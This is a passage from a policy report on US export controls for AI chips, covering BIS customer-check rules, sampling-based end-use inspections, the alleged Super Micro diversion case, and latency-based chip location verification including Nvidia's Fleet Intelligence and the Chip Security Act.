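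BIS has little power over the Portuguese data centre, but it can penalise the American exporter, so the exporter will press the data centre for an answer. The data centre risks losing its supply of chips if it doesn't give one. The answer then becomes part of the exporter's records, which BIS can demand without going through a foreign court.

A company that can't answer is treated the same as one that refuses. This will be hard on colocation operators, which may not know who uses their tenants' servers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give suppliers and operators the information they now need. New contracts probably will, since an operator that can't answer will have trouble buying chips.

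The presumption does not protect against false answers. A data centre with a Chinese customer could describe the customer as a Singaporean software company and supply a certificate of incorporation. If the file looks complete and contains nothing suspicious, the exporter has resolved the red flag and can ship. BIS would have a better record of what the data centre claimed, which could be valuable in a later case, but the chips would already be installed.

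The exporter also has the most influence over the data centre before it ships the chips. If the data centre answers truthfully in January and takes on a large Chinese customer in June, the exporter may not hear about it. The data centre must then apply for its own licence, and someone has to notice if it doesn't. The exporter could ask for an updated customer list with each new order, but a data centre that already has all the chips it wants wouldn't lose any orders by refusing.

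### H200 exports to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies even more heavily on exporters' statements when it licenses chips for China itself. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. President Trump had announced the previous month that the United States would allow H200 exports to China, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

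The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter has to certify several things and supply supporting information:

- American customers have enough of the chips, and the exports won't delay their orders or take factory capacity away from them.
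- Exports to China and Macau come to no more than half of the computing power that American customers have received in the same chip.
- The chips are not for military or weapons use, and no prohibited user will get remote access.
- The Chinese recipient has KYC procedures to prevent such access. The exporter describes these and the site's physical security to BIS.
- BIS has a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries.
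- A recipient that rents out the chips won't pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users, or do so without BIS's authorisation.
- An independent laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory is the best safeguard on the list. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the exporter or the recipient. It chooses its own sample from each batch and confirms that the chips' processing power, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the application stated. This testing would catch an exporter selling faster chips as H200s.

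Laboratory testing can't show where the chips are a month later. The rule also doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers, which would have given BIS an independent list of at least the sampled chips. The testing does have the useful side effect of creating a US export filing for chips made in Taiwan. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so those chips have to pass through the US first.

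The limit on quantity is also fairly easy to check. If American customers have received 600,000 H200s, the exporter can send at most 300,000 to China and Macau. An exporter that wants to sell more has a reason to overstate its American sales, but BIS can compare the sales it reports with the chipmaker's accounts. Only chips for use in the United States count, so BIS would need to watch for chips that an American cloud company bought and then installed in Thailand.

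The certifications about users are much weaker. The recipient's description of its KYC procedures doesn't show whether its staff follow them. The November rule is better in this respect, because it calls for information from the exporter about the checks a data centre has made, including what those checks showed about who owns its customers. The January rule requires the names of remote users, but only those the recipient already intends to serve when the exporter applies. The promise about model weights may be impossible to check, since someone can copy weights to another country without creating a customs record.

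The January rule commits BIS to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. BIS will probably use end-use checks to confirm the chips' location, and its budget will limit how many it can make.

### Facts that come only from the buyer

Under both rules, the buyer supplies most of the facts BIS cares about, and the company selling the chips usually has to check them.

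| Fact | Who knows it first | Who checks it before shipment | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Chipmaker | Independent laboratory, for H200-class exports to China | Tests on other chips of the same model |
| Number of chips shipped | Exporter | BIS, if it looks | Chipmaker's sales and customs records |
| Buyer's ultimate owner | Buyer | Exporter | Company registers |
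| Data centre's customers and their owners | Data centre | Exporter | Payments and company registers |
| Chips available to each customer | Data centre | Exporter, from what the data centre supplies | Scheduler logs and bills |
| Whom a customer is training a model for | Customer | Often nobody | The customer's own contracts |
| Location after delivery | Data centre | Not applicable | Inspection of serial numbers |

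The exception for recommender systems shows how limited the checking can be. The November rule requires no licence if restricted companies use the chips only to rank or suggest products and content, as online shops and social networks do, but the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. A company could run its recommendations on the chips during the day and train a language model on them at night, and the report would look the same. To check how the chips are used, BIS would need job records or chip readings like those described in the previous section.

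The seller has a conflict of interest when it checks a customer, since it makes money only if the customer passes. BIS gave it the job because it is often within reach of US law and can withhold the goods. A sensible exporter would separate checking from selling and let its compliance staff stop a sale without the sales team's approval. It should also keep the evidence it used. Three years later, BIS can compare a dated copy of the company register with a new one, but it can do little with a note that reads "ownership verified".

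BIS's May 2025 guidance on warning signs helps because it directs exporters to facts they can partly check without the buyer's help. According to the National Law Review, it advised them to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. One warning sign is an operator that cannot show its data centre has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered. The Malaysian data centre's 2,000 H100s are rated at 1.4 megawatts in total, before cooling. If its electricity contract is for 1 megawatt, some of the chips may be meant for another site, or the operator may be waiting for a larger grid connection, in which case the power company should have the application.

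The 10-megawatt figure is too high for the November rule. The 758 H100s that would exceed the TPP limit are rated at only about half a megawatt in total. An exporter that looked closely only at data centres above 10 megawatts would miss many that could break the rule.

The guidance is not a regulation, and an exporter doesn't break the law merely by selling to a customer that matches a warning sign. But when BIS tries to prove a violation, an exporter that ignored a published sign will find it harder to deny that it knew what was happening.

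### The burden on exporters and data centres

Law firms that advise the industry expect this to be expensive. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a "significant new compliance burden" for chip designers, exporters, data-centre operators and cloud providers. WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP limit "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, an abandoned Biden-era plan to license chips worldwide, would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

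The Bureau of Industry and Security's paperwork estimates are unrealistic for H200 exports. In the January rule, it estimated that an ordinary licence application takes 29.7 minutes and that retaining records for five years takes less than a minute, but those are averages for all kinds of exports. An H200 application needs sales data, a statement about factory capacity, a description of the recipient's security and a list of remote users, which will take longer than half an hour to collect.

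The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to avoid restrictions on buying chips by renting them in a third country. That is a good reason for some kind of check on customers. A data centre already has most of the basic information in its billing records. Finding out who owns the customer is extra work, but banks do it routinely, and a customer renting several hundred H100s is spending millions of dollars a year.

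The complaint is much stronger for indirect access. A data centre can ask a start-up who owns it, but can't easily find out whether the start-up is training a model for a client in Shenzhen, to whom it may have promised confidentiality. BIS could make this easier by stating what information it considers sufficient, such as a signed list of the customer's own clients above a certain size. Companies can ask for that in their comments on the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

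A foreign data centre could also challenge BIS's authority by arguing that it lacks the power to license a computing service. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access to chips, the Remote Access Security Act, and that Congress has not passed it. The exporter's duty to collect customer records looks safer from challenge, because it is a condition of shipping a physical chip, which BIS clearly has the power to control.

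## Tracing and inspecting chips on site

Sales and shipping records can show that 2,000 H100s reached the Malaysian data centre in the spring, but someone has to inspect the site to find out whether they are still there in December. BIS does this through end-use checks.

A pre-licence check can show whether the buyer exists and has a building with enough power for the chips, but only a post-shipment verification can show whether the chips are there.

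In a check, officials determine whether the company is genuine, whether it received what it ordered, and whether it has used up or re-exported the goods. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) describes three possible results. "Favorable" means officials detected no violation. "Unfavorable" means they found one, or that the company gave false information. "Unverified" means they couldn't tell, perhaps because they couldn't find the company or trace the goods. BIS told the Senate investigators in June 2024 that about a quarter of checks are unfavorable or unverified.

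A data centre with 1,900 of its 2,000 chips could easily pass an inspection if the official only walks past the servers. To notice that 100 are missing, the official has to check individual chips against a list.

### A procedure for counting chips

An inspection of the Malaysian data centre's 250 eight-chip servers could go as follows.

1. Choose the site. BIS should send most of its inspectors where the risk looks highest, for instance to sites with large orders, unclear ownership or too little power for their chips. Megaspeed, whose inspection a later section covers, would rank high on the first two. A letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) describes it as a Singapore-based spin-off of a Chinese state-owned cloud company that imported over $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. BIS should also pick a few sites at random, or a smuggler who learns what makes a site look risky can avoid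 inspection altogether.

2. Reconcile the lists. The inspector gets the serial numbers from the server maker and compares them with the data centre's inventory before travelling. Suppose 12 of the maker's 2,000 numbers are absent from the inventory, which has 12 unfamiliar ones instead. The data centre says that it returned 12 faulty chips and received replacements. The chipmaker can confirm this from its own repair records, so nobody needs to ask the data centre for proof.

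3. Draw a random sample from the reconciled list. The inspector should do this with their own software and reveal the serial numbers only on arrival. An operator that receives the numbers a week earlier needs to have only those chips in place.

4. Read each chip's identity from the hardware and compare it with the label. Nvidia's management software displays a chip's serial number, but the operator controls the machine it runs on and could make it display a false one. Recent data-centre chips offer a better test, because they can sign a random number with a secret key built in at the factory. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks first, so that the operator can't pass the number to the real chip in another country and relay its reply.

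5. Follow up any gaps. A chip may be away for repair or in another of the company's buildings, and the inspector should ask to see the repair papers or the other building that day. If the data centre has sold it to another Malaysian company, that sale may have needed a licence. The November rule covers transfers within the five higher-risk countries as well as shipments to them, according to Morrison Foerster.

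6. Return unannounced. An operator with two sites could move chips from one to the other for an inspection. A second visit a few weeks later makes that much harder, as does inspecting both sites on the same day.

Operators will object to step 4 because opening a server or taking it off the network interrupts paying customers. The inspector can reduce the disruption by having software read all 2,000 serial numbers while the servers run, then testing only the sampled chips by hand.

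### How many chips to sample

If a share p of the chips is missing, a randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n chips in a sample are present is therefore about (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives:

Probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, an inspector who samples 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, because the chance of finding none is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If only 1% are missing, the same sample has a 45% chance of finding a gap, and the inspector needs to sample about 300 chips to reach 95%.

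| Share missing | Chips missing out of 2,000 | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 100 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 40 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 20 | 299 | 459 |

The formula slightly overstates the sample needed at a small site, because the inspector never draws the same chip twice. If 20 chips out of 2,000 were missing, a sample of about 277 would be enough.

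The size of the site otherwise makes little difference, so a sample of 59 chips can reveal a 5% shortfall among 2,000 chips or among 100,000. But 5% of 100,000 is 5,000 chips, enough for a serious training cluster. At a large site, the inspector should therefore base the sample size on the smallest number of missing chips that would matter. If that number is 758 H100s, the point at which the November rule requires a licence for remote access, it is 0.76% of a site with 100,000 chips, and the inspector would need to sample about 394.

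Finding every server in a sample doesn't prove that every chip is there. If the inspector finds all 59, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are missing, but at the Malaysian site that means up to 12 of the 250 servers could still be missing. To have a 95% chance of finding a single missing server, they would have to check 238 of the 250.

The calculation assumes a random sample, which an operator can undermine without forging anything. Suppose ten of the 59 sampled chips are listed in a hall that the operator says is closed for maintenance. If the inspector accepts ten others as substitutes, the operator has chosen part of the sample, and every missing chip could be one listed in the closed hall. The inspector should count those ten chips as missing until someone can inspect them.

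Sampling also assumes that the list is accurate. If the data centre sells 100 chips and removes them from its inventory, a sample drawn from that inventory will never include them, so the inspector should start from the server maker's list of deliveries. That list won't include extra chips that came through another importer. To look for those, the inspector can pick racks at random and check whether their chips are on the list.

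The chip identities also have to be trustworthy. If the operator has put the right labels on the wrong hardware, checking 300 labels is no more likely to reveal a discrepancy than checking three.

Finally, the formula assumes that each chip in the sample is drawn independently, so the inspector should spread the 59 chips across the whole site. Opening eight servers and reading all 64 chips in them would be quicker, but chips usually disappear in whole servers, so this amounts to a sample of eight. If 5% of the servers are missing, the inspector then has only a 34% chance of finding a gap. Spreading the sample is slower but works whether the operator removed whole servers or single chips.

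### Consent and refusal

A BIS officer has no power to enter a building in Malaysia, so an on-site check there requires the consent of both the company and the Malaysian government. A government may want notice or insist on sending its own official. In China, BIS arranges checks through the Chinese commerce ministry, so it can't realistically make surprise visits to the sites that receive H200s under the January rule.

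The November rule gives Malaysia and the other four higher-risk countries a reason to cooperate. When BIS reviews licence applications for these countries, it will consider how well each one coordinates with it on enforcement, according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. If a government blocks inspections, its own companies may find it harder to get chips. The rule would put less pressure on American-owned data centres there, since they don't need a licence.

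If BIS can't complete a check, it can put the company on the Unverified List, its public list of foreign companies whose legitimacy it couldn't confirm. US exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for sales to that company. Before shipping it goods that need no licence, they must get the company's signed statement of how it will use them and its agreement to cooperate with end-use checks. A company can get off the list by letting BIS verify it.

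The Entity List is more severe. BIS lists companies that it reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to sell these companies most or all goods under the EAR, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

Under a policy it announced in October 2022, BIS begins the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A request made on 1 March could therefore lead to an Unverified List entry from 30 April and an Entity List entry from 29 June at the earliest. The policy penalises companies that would have let the inspectors in, but without it a government could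 protect smugglers by refusing visas to inspectors.

Four months is also long enough to remove all the chips from a data centre. Neither list brings back chips that have already gone, and the threat of being listed works best on companies that want to keep buying. A large cloud provider could lose its business if it were put on the Entity List, but a front company set up to buy one consignment loses almost nothing, and its owners can register another.

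After an unfavorable check, BIS adds the foreign company to an internal watch list, so its officials look more closely at future licence applications involving it. BIS also sends agents from the nearest US field office to ask the exporter what it knew. The exporter is subject to US law, and its emails may show what happened to the missing chips better than another trip to Malaysia would.

Host governments also complain about access. In November 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry said that Super Micro, an American server maker, had cooperated only to a limited extent with its investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. The company replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026). BIS needs permission to enter a warehouse in Singapore, but Singapore's inspectors also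 need serial numbers from the American maker.

### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 took place before shipment and 1,786 after. Export control officers, the BIS officials posted at US embassies and consulates, made about 88% of all the checks.

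These numbers cover every kind of controlled good, from firearms to machine tools. BIS doesn't appear to publish a separate count for AI chips, so people outside the government can't tell what share of exported chips it has inspected.

The total number of checks has been growing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, so the 2025 total is 22% higher than the 2023 one. But BIS made only about one pre-licence check for every 565 licence applications in calendar year 2025, when it processed about 30,500 applications.

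Senate investigators reported in December 2024 that BIS had 11 export control officers, based in Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Taiwan, Turkey, Singapore, Hong Kong, China and India. It also had an analyst in Canada. Each officer also covers the surrounding area. If BIS still had 11 officers in fiscal 2025, each made almost 150 checks that year on average, or about three a week, in addition to travel and other work.

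BIS sends teams of two agents, called Sentinel teams, to countries outside every officer's area. A team usually makes 25 to 30 checks in a week. The programme had no budget line of its own. BIS could check companies in each country only every two or three years, so an H100 that arrived just after one visit might be obsolete by the next.

BIS also didn't always focus its checks where trade patterns suggested diversion. Exports from four large American chipmakers to Armenia were almost 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, and press reports had named the country as a route for chips to Russia. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia and none in Georgia, another suspected route.

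BIS has received more funding since then. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that it includes money to hire officers in Taiwan and Finland. Neither posting is in Malaysia, and the closest officer to that country is the one in Singapore.

Counting chips properly would take much longer than an ordinary check. A Sentinel team that makes 25 to 30 checks a week has an hour or two for each, including the drive. If an inspector needs five minutes to find, read and test one chip, a sample of 59 would take about five hours, and a sample of 300 would take 25 hours, or about three working days. A team that now checks 25 companies in a week could count chips at perhaps five data centres in that time using the smaller sample, or at one or two using the larger.

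The number of checks is a poor measure of how well BIS is tracing AI chips. BIS could raise the total by making shorter visits, while longer visits to count chips carefully would lower it. GAO similarly criticized BIS's workload figures for giving the number of checks without the time or staff each one takes. GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. BIS could also publish how many of its checks involved advanced chips, and how many of those included reading serial numbers.

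### Inspecting by video

Avellar compares on-site inspections with two remote methods. In a remote video inspection, the operator shows the racks on camera. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an auditor watches live and tells the person with the camera where to go and what to open.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The inspector can touch and test the hardware | Cost, travel and the need for consent | High-risk exports, and sites where another check failed |
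| Remote video inspection | Cheap, with no travel | The operator can stage the scene or generate the video with AI | Routine checks of low-risk sites |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | The operator doesn't know what the auditor will ask to see | The auditor still sees only what the camera sends | Routine checks where the auditor has the serial-number list |

The walkthrough is the better of the two remote methods. An operator that chooses the route can avoid empty racks or send a recording from last year. If the auditor instead asks for rack 14, then the third server from the top, then the sixth chip, the operator has to show that chip within a minute or two. The auditor can also ask someone to unplug the server and check whether it disappears from the cluster's monitoring screen.

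Even a well-directed walkthrough is weak evidence of location, because data halls look much alike and the camera could be in a different country. The auditor could also time a signed reply from the chip, which gives a rough idea of where the chip is. The next section explains how this works.

Avellar suggests starting with a delay-based location check and adding a video or site inspection when something looks wrong. BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could carry out these checks. BIS could require the exporter to do them as a condition of the export, which would help with BIS's shortage of officers. But an exporter that inspects its own customer has the same conflict of interest as one that checks the customer's ownership papers, and there is not yet a system for accrediting independent auditors.

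Avellar also argues that a method is worth using if it makes evasion more expensive, even if evasion is still possible. That is fair, but whether the added expense deters a smuggler depends on how much the smuggler stands to earn. A smuggler probably wouldn't fake a live, directed walkthrough of 250 servers for a handful of chips, but might for a shipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

### The Super Micro case

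In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to China (*United States v. Liaw*). They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

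According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and the defendants then had them repackaged and sent to China. Prosecutors allege that when the manufacturer's auditors checked the buyer, they saw non-working replicas in a rented warehouse while the real servers were already on their way to China. Prosecutors also allege that one auditor missed the audit while enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and that Sun supplied photos and videos of the warehouse (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*).

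The same thing allegedly happened to the US government. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses Sun of helping to stage replicas in December 2025 and making false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the servers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Sun's plea doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty. Chang was still at large on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), which lists Liaw's next court date as 3 May 2027 and Sun's sentencing as 8 September 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies, and it has cut ties with all three.

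If the allegations are true, counting more servers would not have helped. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, far more than any of the samples above. Replicas with plausible labels will match the expected count however many servers the inspector includes. The inspector needed to switch on a few randomly chosen servers and query the chips for their identifiers, a test that a non-working replica would have failed at once.

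The servers were also supposed to be in storage, which makes an inspection harder. In a working data centre, an inspector can see whether a server is running and use the electricity meter to partly confirm it. Neither check works on boxed servers, and delay-based location checks don't work on a chip that is switched off. An inspector in a warehouse should have some of the boxes opened and the servers connected to power. They should also ask why a company would leave expensive equipment idle when it loses value every month.

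The alleged staging required knowing when the inspectors would come. A few days' notice gives a dishonest company time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers and rehearse its answers, but not to bring hundreds of real servers back from China. Where the host government insists on notice, BIS could name the city and the week in advance and give the address on the morning of the inspection. It could also return soon after a company passes an inspection, when the company has no reason to expect another and may have removed the dummy servers.

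A visit before delivery can also fail if someone at the chip company hides a problem from the inspectors. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected a data centre in September 2025 where a buyer was supposedly going to install 130 servers, each with Nvidia's B300 chips. The buyer had presented a price quotation as its lease, and the space was too small for the servers. An Nvidia manager allegedly knew this and hid it from the colleagues inspecting the site, according to UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, a Taiwanese news report. Nvidia says its investigation found no sign that its employees knew of the alleged diversion. A manager at the data-centre company, also a defendant, denies any crime and compares his firm to a landlord.

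An inspector could have caught the problem by taking measurements and phoning the landlord's head office. The sale went ahead, and prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China, some through Indonesia or Japan. The other 56 were still in Taiwan when customs officers asked for an export permit and the trader produced false papers to get one.

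## Using signals from the chips to check location

An inspector might visit the Malaysian data centre once a year, but regulators could check the location of its chips every day using location attestation. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Satellite positioning is a poor substitute because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

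### From reply time to distance

A check has four steps.

1. A "landmark" server, whose own location the checker knows, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into its hardware, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, which ties the key to one particular chip. Engineers call this proof of identity hardware attestation.
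4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Distance ≤ signal speed in fibre × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds (ms), the signal has travelled at most 200,000 × 0.01 = 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Mainland China is about 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest, so the chip can't be there. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Jakarta.

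A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, since radio links and some newer fibres carry signals almost that fast. The limit then becomes 1,500 km, which still excludes China.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

No signal can travel faster than light, but indirect cable routes, network congestion and the time the chip needs to sign its reply can all add delay, which makes the circle bigger. If signing takes 5 ms, a chip in the next room could appear to be up to 500 km away. The checker can subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time the hardware could need, because subtracting more might make a distant chip seem closer than it is. Repeating the question and keeping the fastest reply also helps.

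A dishonest operator faces the same physical limit. Suppose it has moved a chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and left a computer in Malaysia to relay messages. The round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 26 ms by fibre, so the operator can't return a reply within 10 ms.

A 30 ms reply means the chip is within 3,000 km of the server. That range includes both Shenzhen and Kuala Lumpur, where a chip on a congested network might take just as long to reply. The checker could then try a server in Hong Kong. If the chip replies in 3 ms, it is within 300 km of Hong Kong and cannot be in Malaysia. A careful smuggler would delay every reply so that no server got a fast one. Slow replies to every server would give the regulator a good reason to send an inspector, but they would not prove diversion.

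| Result | What it establishes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fast signed reply to a server near the declared site | The chip's key is inside the circle | Check who uses the chip |
| Slow signed reply | The key works, but the chip could be near or far | Repeat the test, using other landmarks |
| Fast signed reply to a server far from the declared site | The chip's key is not at the declared site | Ask for shipping papers and inspect |
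| No reply | The chip may be off, offline, broken, in transit or hidden | Ask for repair and delivery records, then inspect |
| Fast replies with one key from two distant places | Someone has copied the key | Test both machines in person |

The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so to show that it is not in China, a chip in Hanoi would have to reply to a landmark in the city within about 1.4 ms, including the time it takes to sign the reply. A landmark is also useful only if its location is certain. A regulator that rents a landmark server from a cloud company depends on that company to report the server's location truthfully.

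### Claimed and measured accuracy

Supporters of the method make quite different claims about its accuracy. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety laws, says it can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expects it to identify the country the chip is in.

By the formula, a chip must reply within 0.8 ms to prove that it is within 80 km of a landmark, so the landmark would have to be in the same area and the chip would have to sign its reply almost instantly. A checker could locate the chip more precisely by learning how long replies from known sites usually take and comparing several landmarks. But the result is an estimate that an operator can distort by delaying some replies more than others. A regulator that doesn't trust the operator can more safely expect country-level accuracy, and even that will fail near some borders.

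The main public test is a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Transformer and Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, both cite it as evidence that the method works, but neither gives an error distance or describes an attempt to cheat. Nvidia demonstrated its own version privately in 2025 but doesn't appear to have published any accuracy measurements. There is good reason to think the method can work, because the physics is simple and the chips can already sign messages, but it is still unknown how often the method would wrongly flag a data centre whose location was declared correctly.

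Checking location this way would be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, less than 3% of the budget the administration has requested for BIS. Updating the chips' firmware might cost under $1 million. The H100 demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so the cost could be lower.

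### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells a form of this. Its Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program can read data from the chips but can't change anything, and it sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

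Nvidia's software is officially for monitoring the health of a customer's chips. Its data include power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese account of reporting by The Register. An Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to a report carried by TRT World.

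Reports differ on which Nvidia chips get cryptographic attestation from Fleet Intelligence. CafeF says all of Nvidia's data-centre chips have a factory certificate, which the software uses to sign its data. TecnoAndroid reports that the software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only for the last two. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips. If TecnoAndroid is right, Fleet Intelligence would show readings for the Malaysian data centre's 2,000 H100s without proving which chips they came from, even though the demonstration showed that H100s can sign. The older A100 isn't in any of the generations TecnoAndroid lists.

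It is also unclear how much location data Nvidia itself can see. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. This is hard to reconcile with software that reports to Nvidia's own cloud, unless customers can switch the location data off or keep it private. BIS should find out which is the case, because it can demand any location data that Nvidia holds.

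### The announcement of 30 November 2026

Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary product. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee three days later.

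That number is only twice the fleet of the single developer in the earlier compute-accounting example. Nvidia did not say how many of the chips are in countries with a high risk of diversion, or how many belong to the neoclouds that now have to enrol. It also gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid, and did not explain how audits would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no penalty for customers that fail to comply, though the obvious one would be to stop selling to them.

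### Independent evidence or a better company record

A signed and timed reply from a chip is much better evidence for a regulator checking a data centre than an inventory is. The operator can type any serial number into a spreadsheet, but it can't sign with a key it doesn't have or make a signal travel faster than light.

The reliability of the measured delay depends on which machine measures it. If Nvidia's server does, the operator can only make the delay longer. If the program on the customer's machine measures the delay and includes it in a report, an operator that has altered the program could enter any number, even if the report is signed. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for flaws, but doesn't show which version a particular data centre is running.

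Nvidia makes the chips and the keys, writes the software, runs the servers and holds the results. It also earns money from the customers it is checking. Transformer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By December 2026, according to CafeF, he had acknowledged that some chips had been diverted to China. Fleet Intelligence data is therefore best treated as a supplier's record, which is unusually hard for the data centre to forge but still depends on Nvidia.

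BIS could make the evidence more independent by running its own landmarks. It would send random numbers to the chips, time their replies and use Nvidia's certificates only to check the signatures. BIS would still depend on Nvidia to be honest about its keys, but no longer to report the chips' replies.

The replies also don't solve the completeness problem, because a smuggler won't install the software. BIS would need the server maker's delivery list to know which chips should reply. If the list has 2,000 serial numbers for the Malaysian site and 1,950 of those chips reply from nearby, BIS can ask the data centre to explain each of the other 50.

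### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make some form of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. It does not insist on signals from the chip. The June 2026 text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), accepts several mechanisms:

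- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary that keeps continuous, secure control of them, or from another company that Commerce considers reliable.
- Ping-based location verification, which is the timed reply described above.

The second option, which the bill calls an attestation, is a statement signed by a company, not a random number signed by a chip. If Commerce accepted such statements widely, much of the new system would depend on the kind of declaration that regulators already have trouble checking. Because the option requires continuous control, it is more reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers than for a distributor.

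The Chip Security Act has become weaker since its introduction. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a supporter of the bill with no legal training, compares the first version with the one a House committee passed in March. The June text weakens the bill further.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
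| Reports to BIS when a mechanism can't rule out diversion | Required, within 180 days | Required, within one year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

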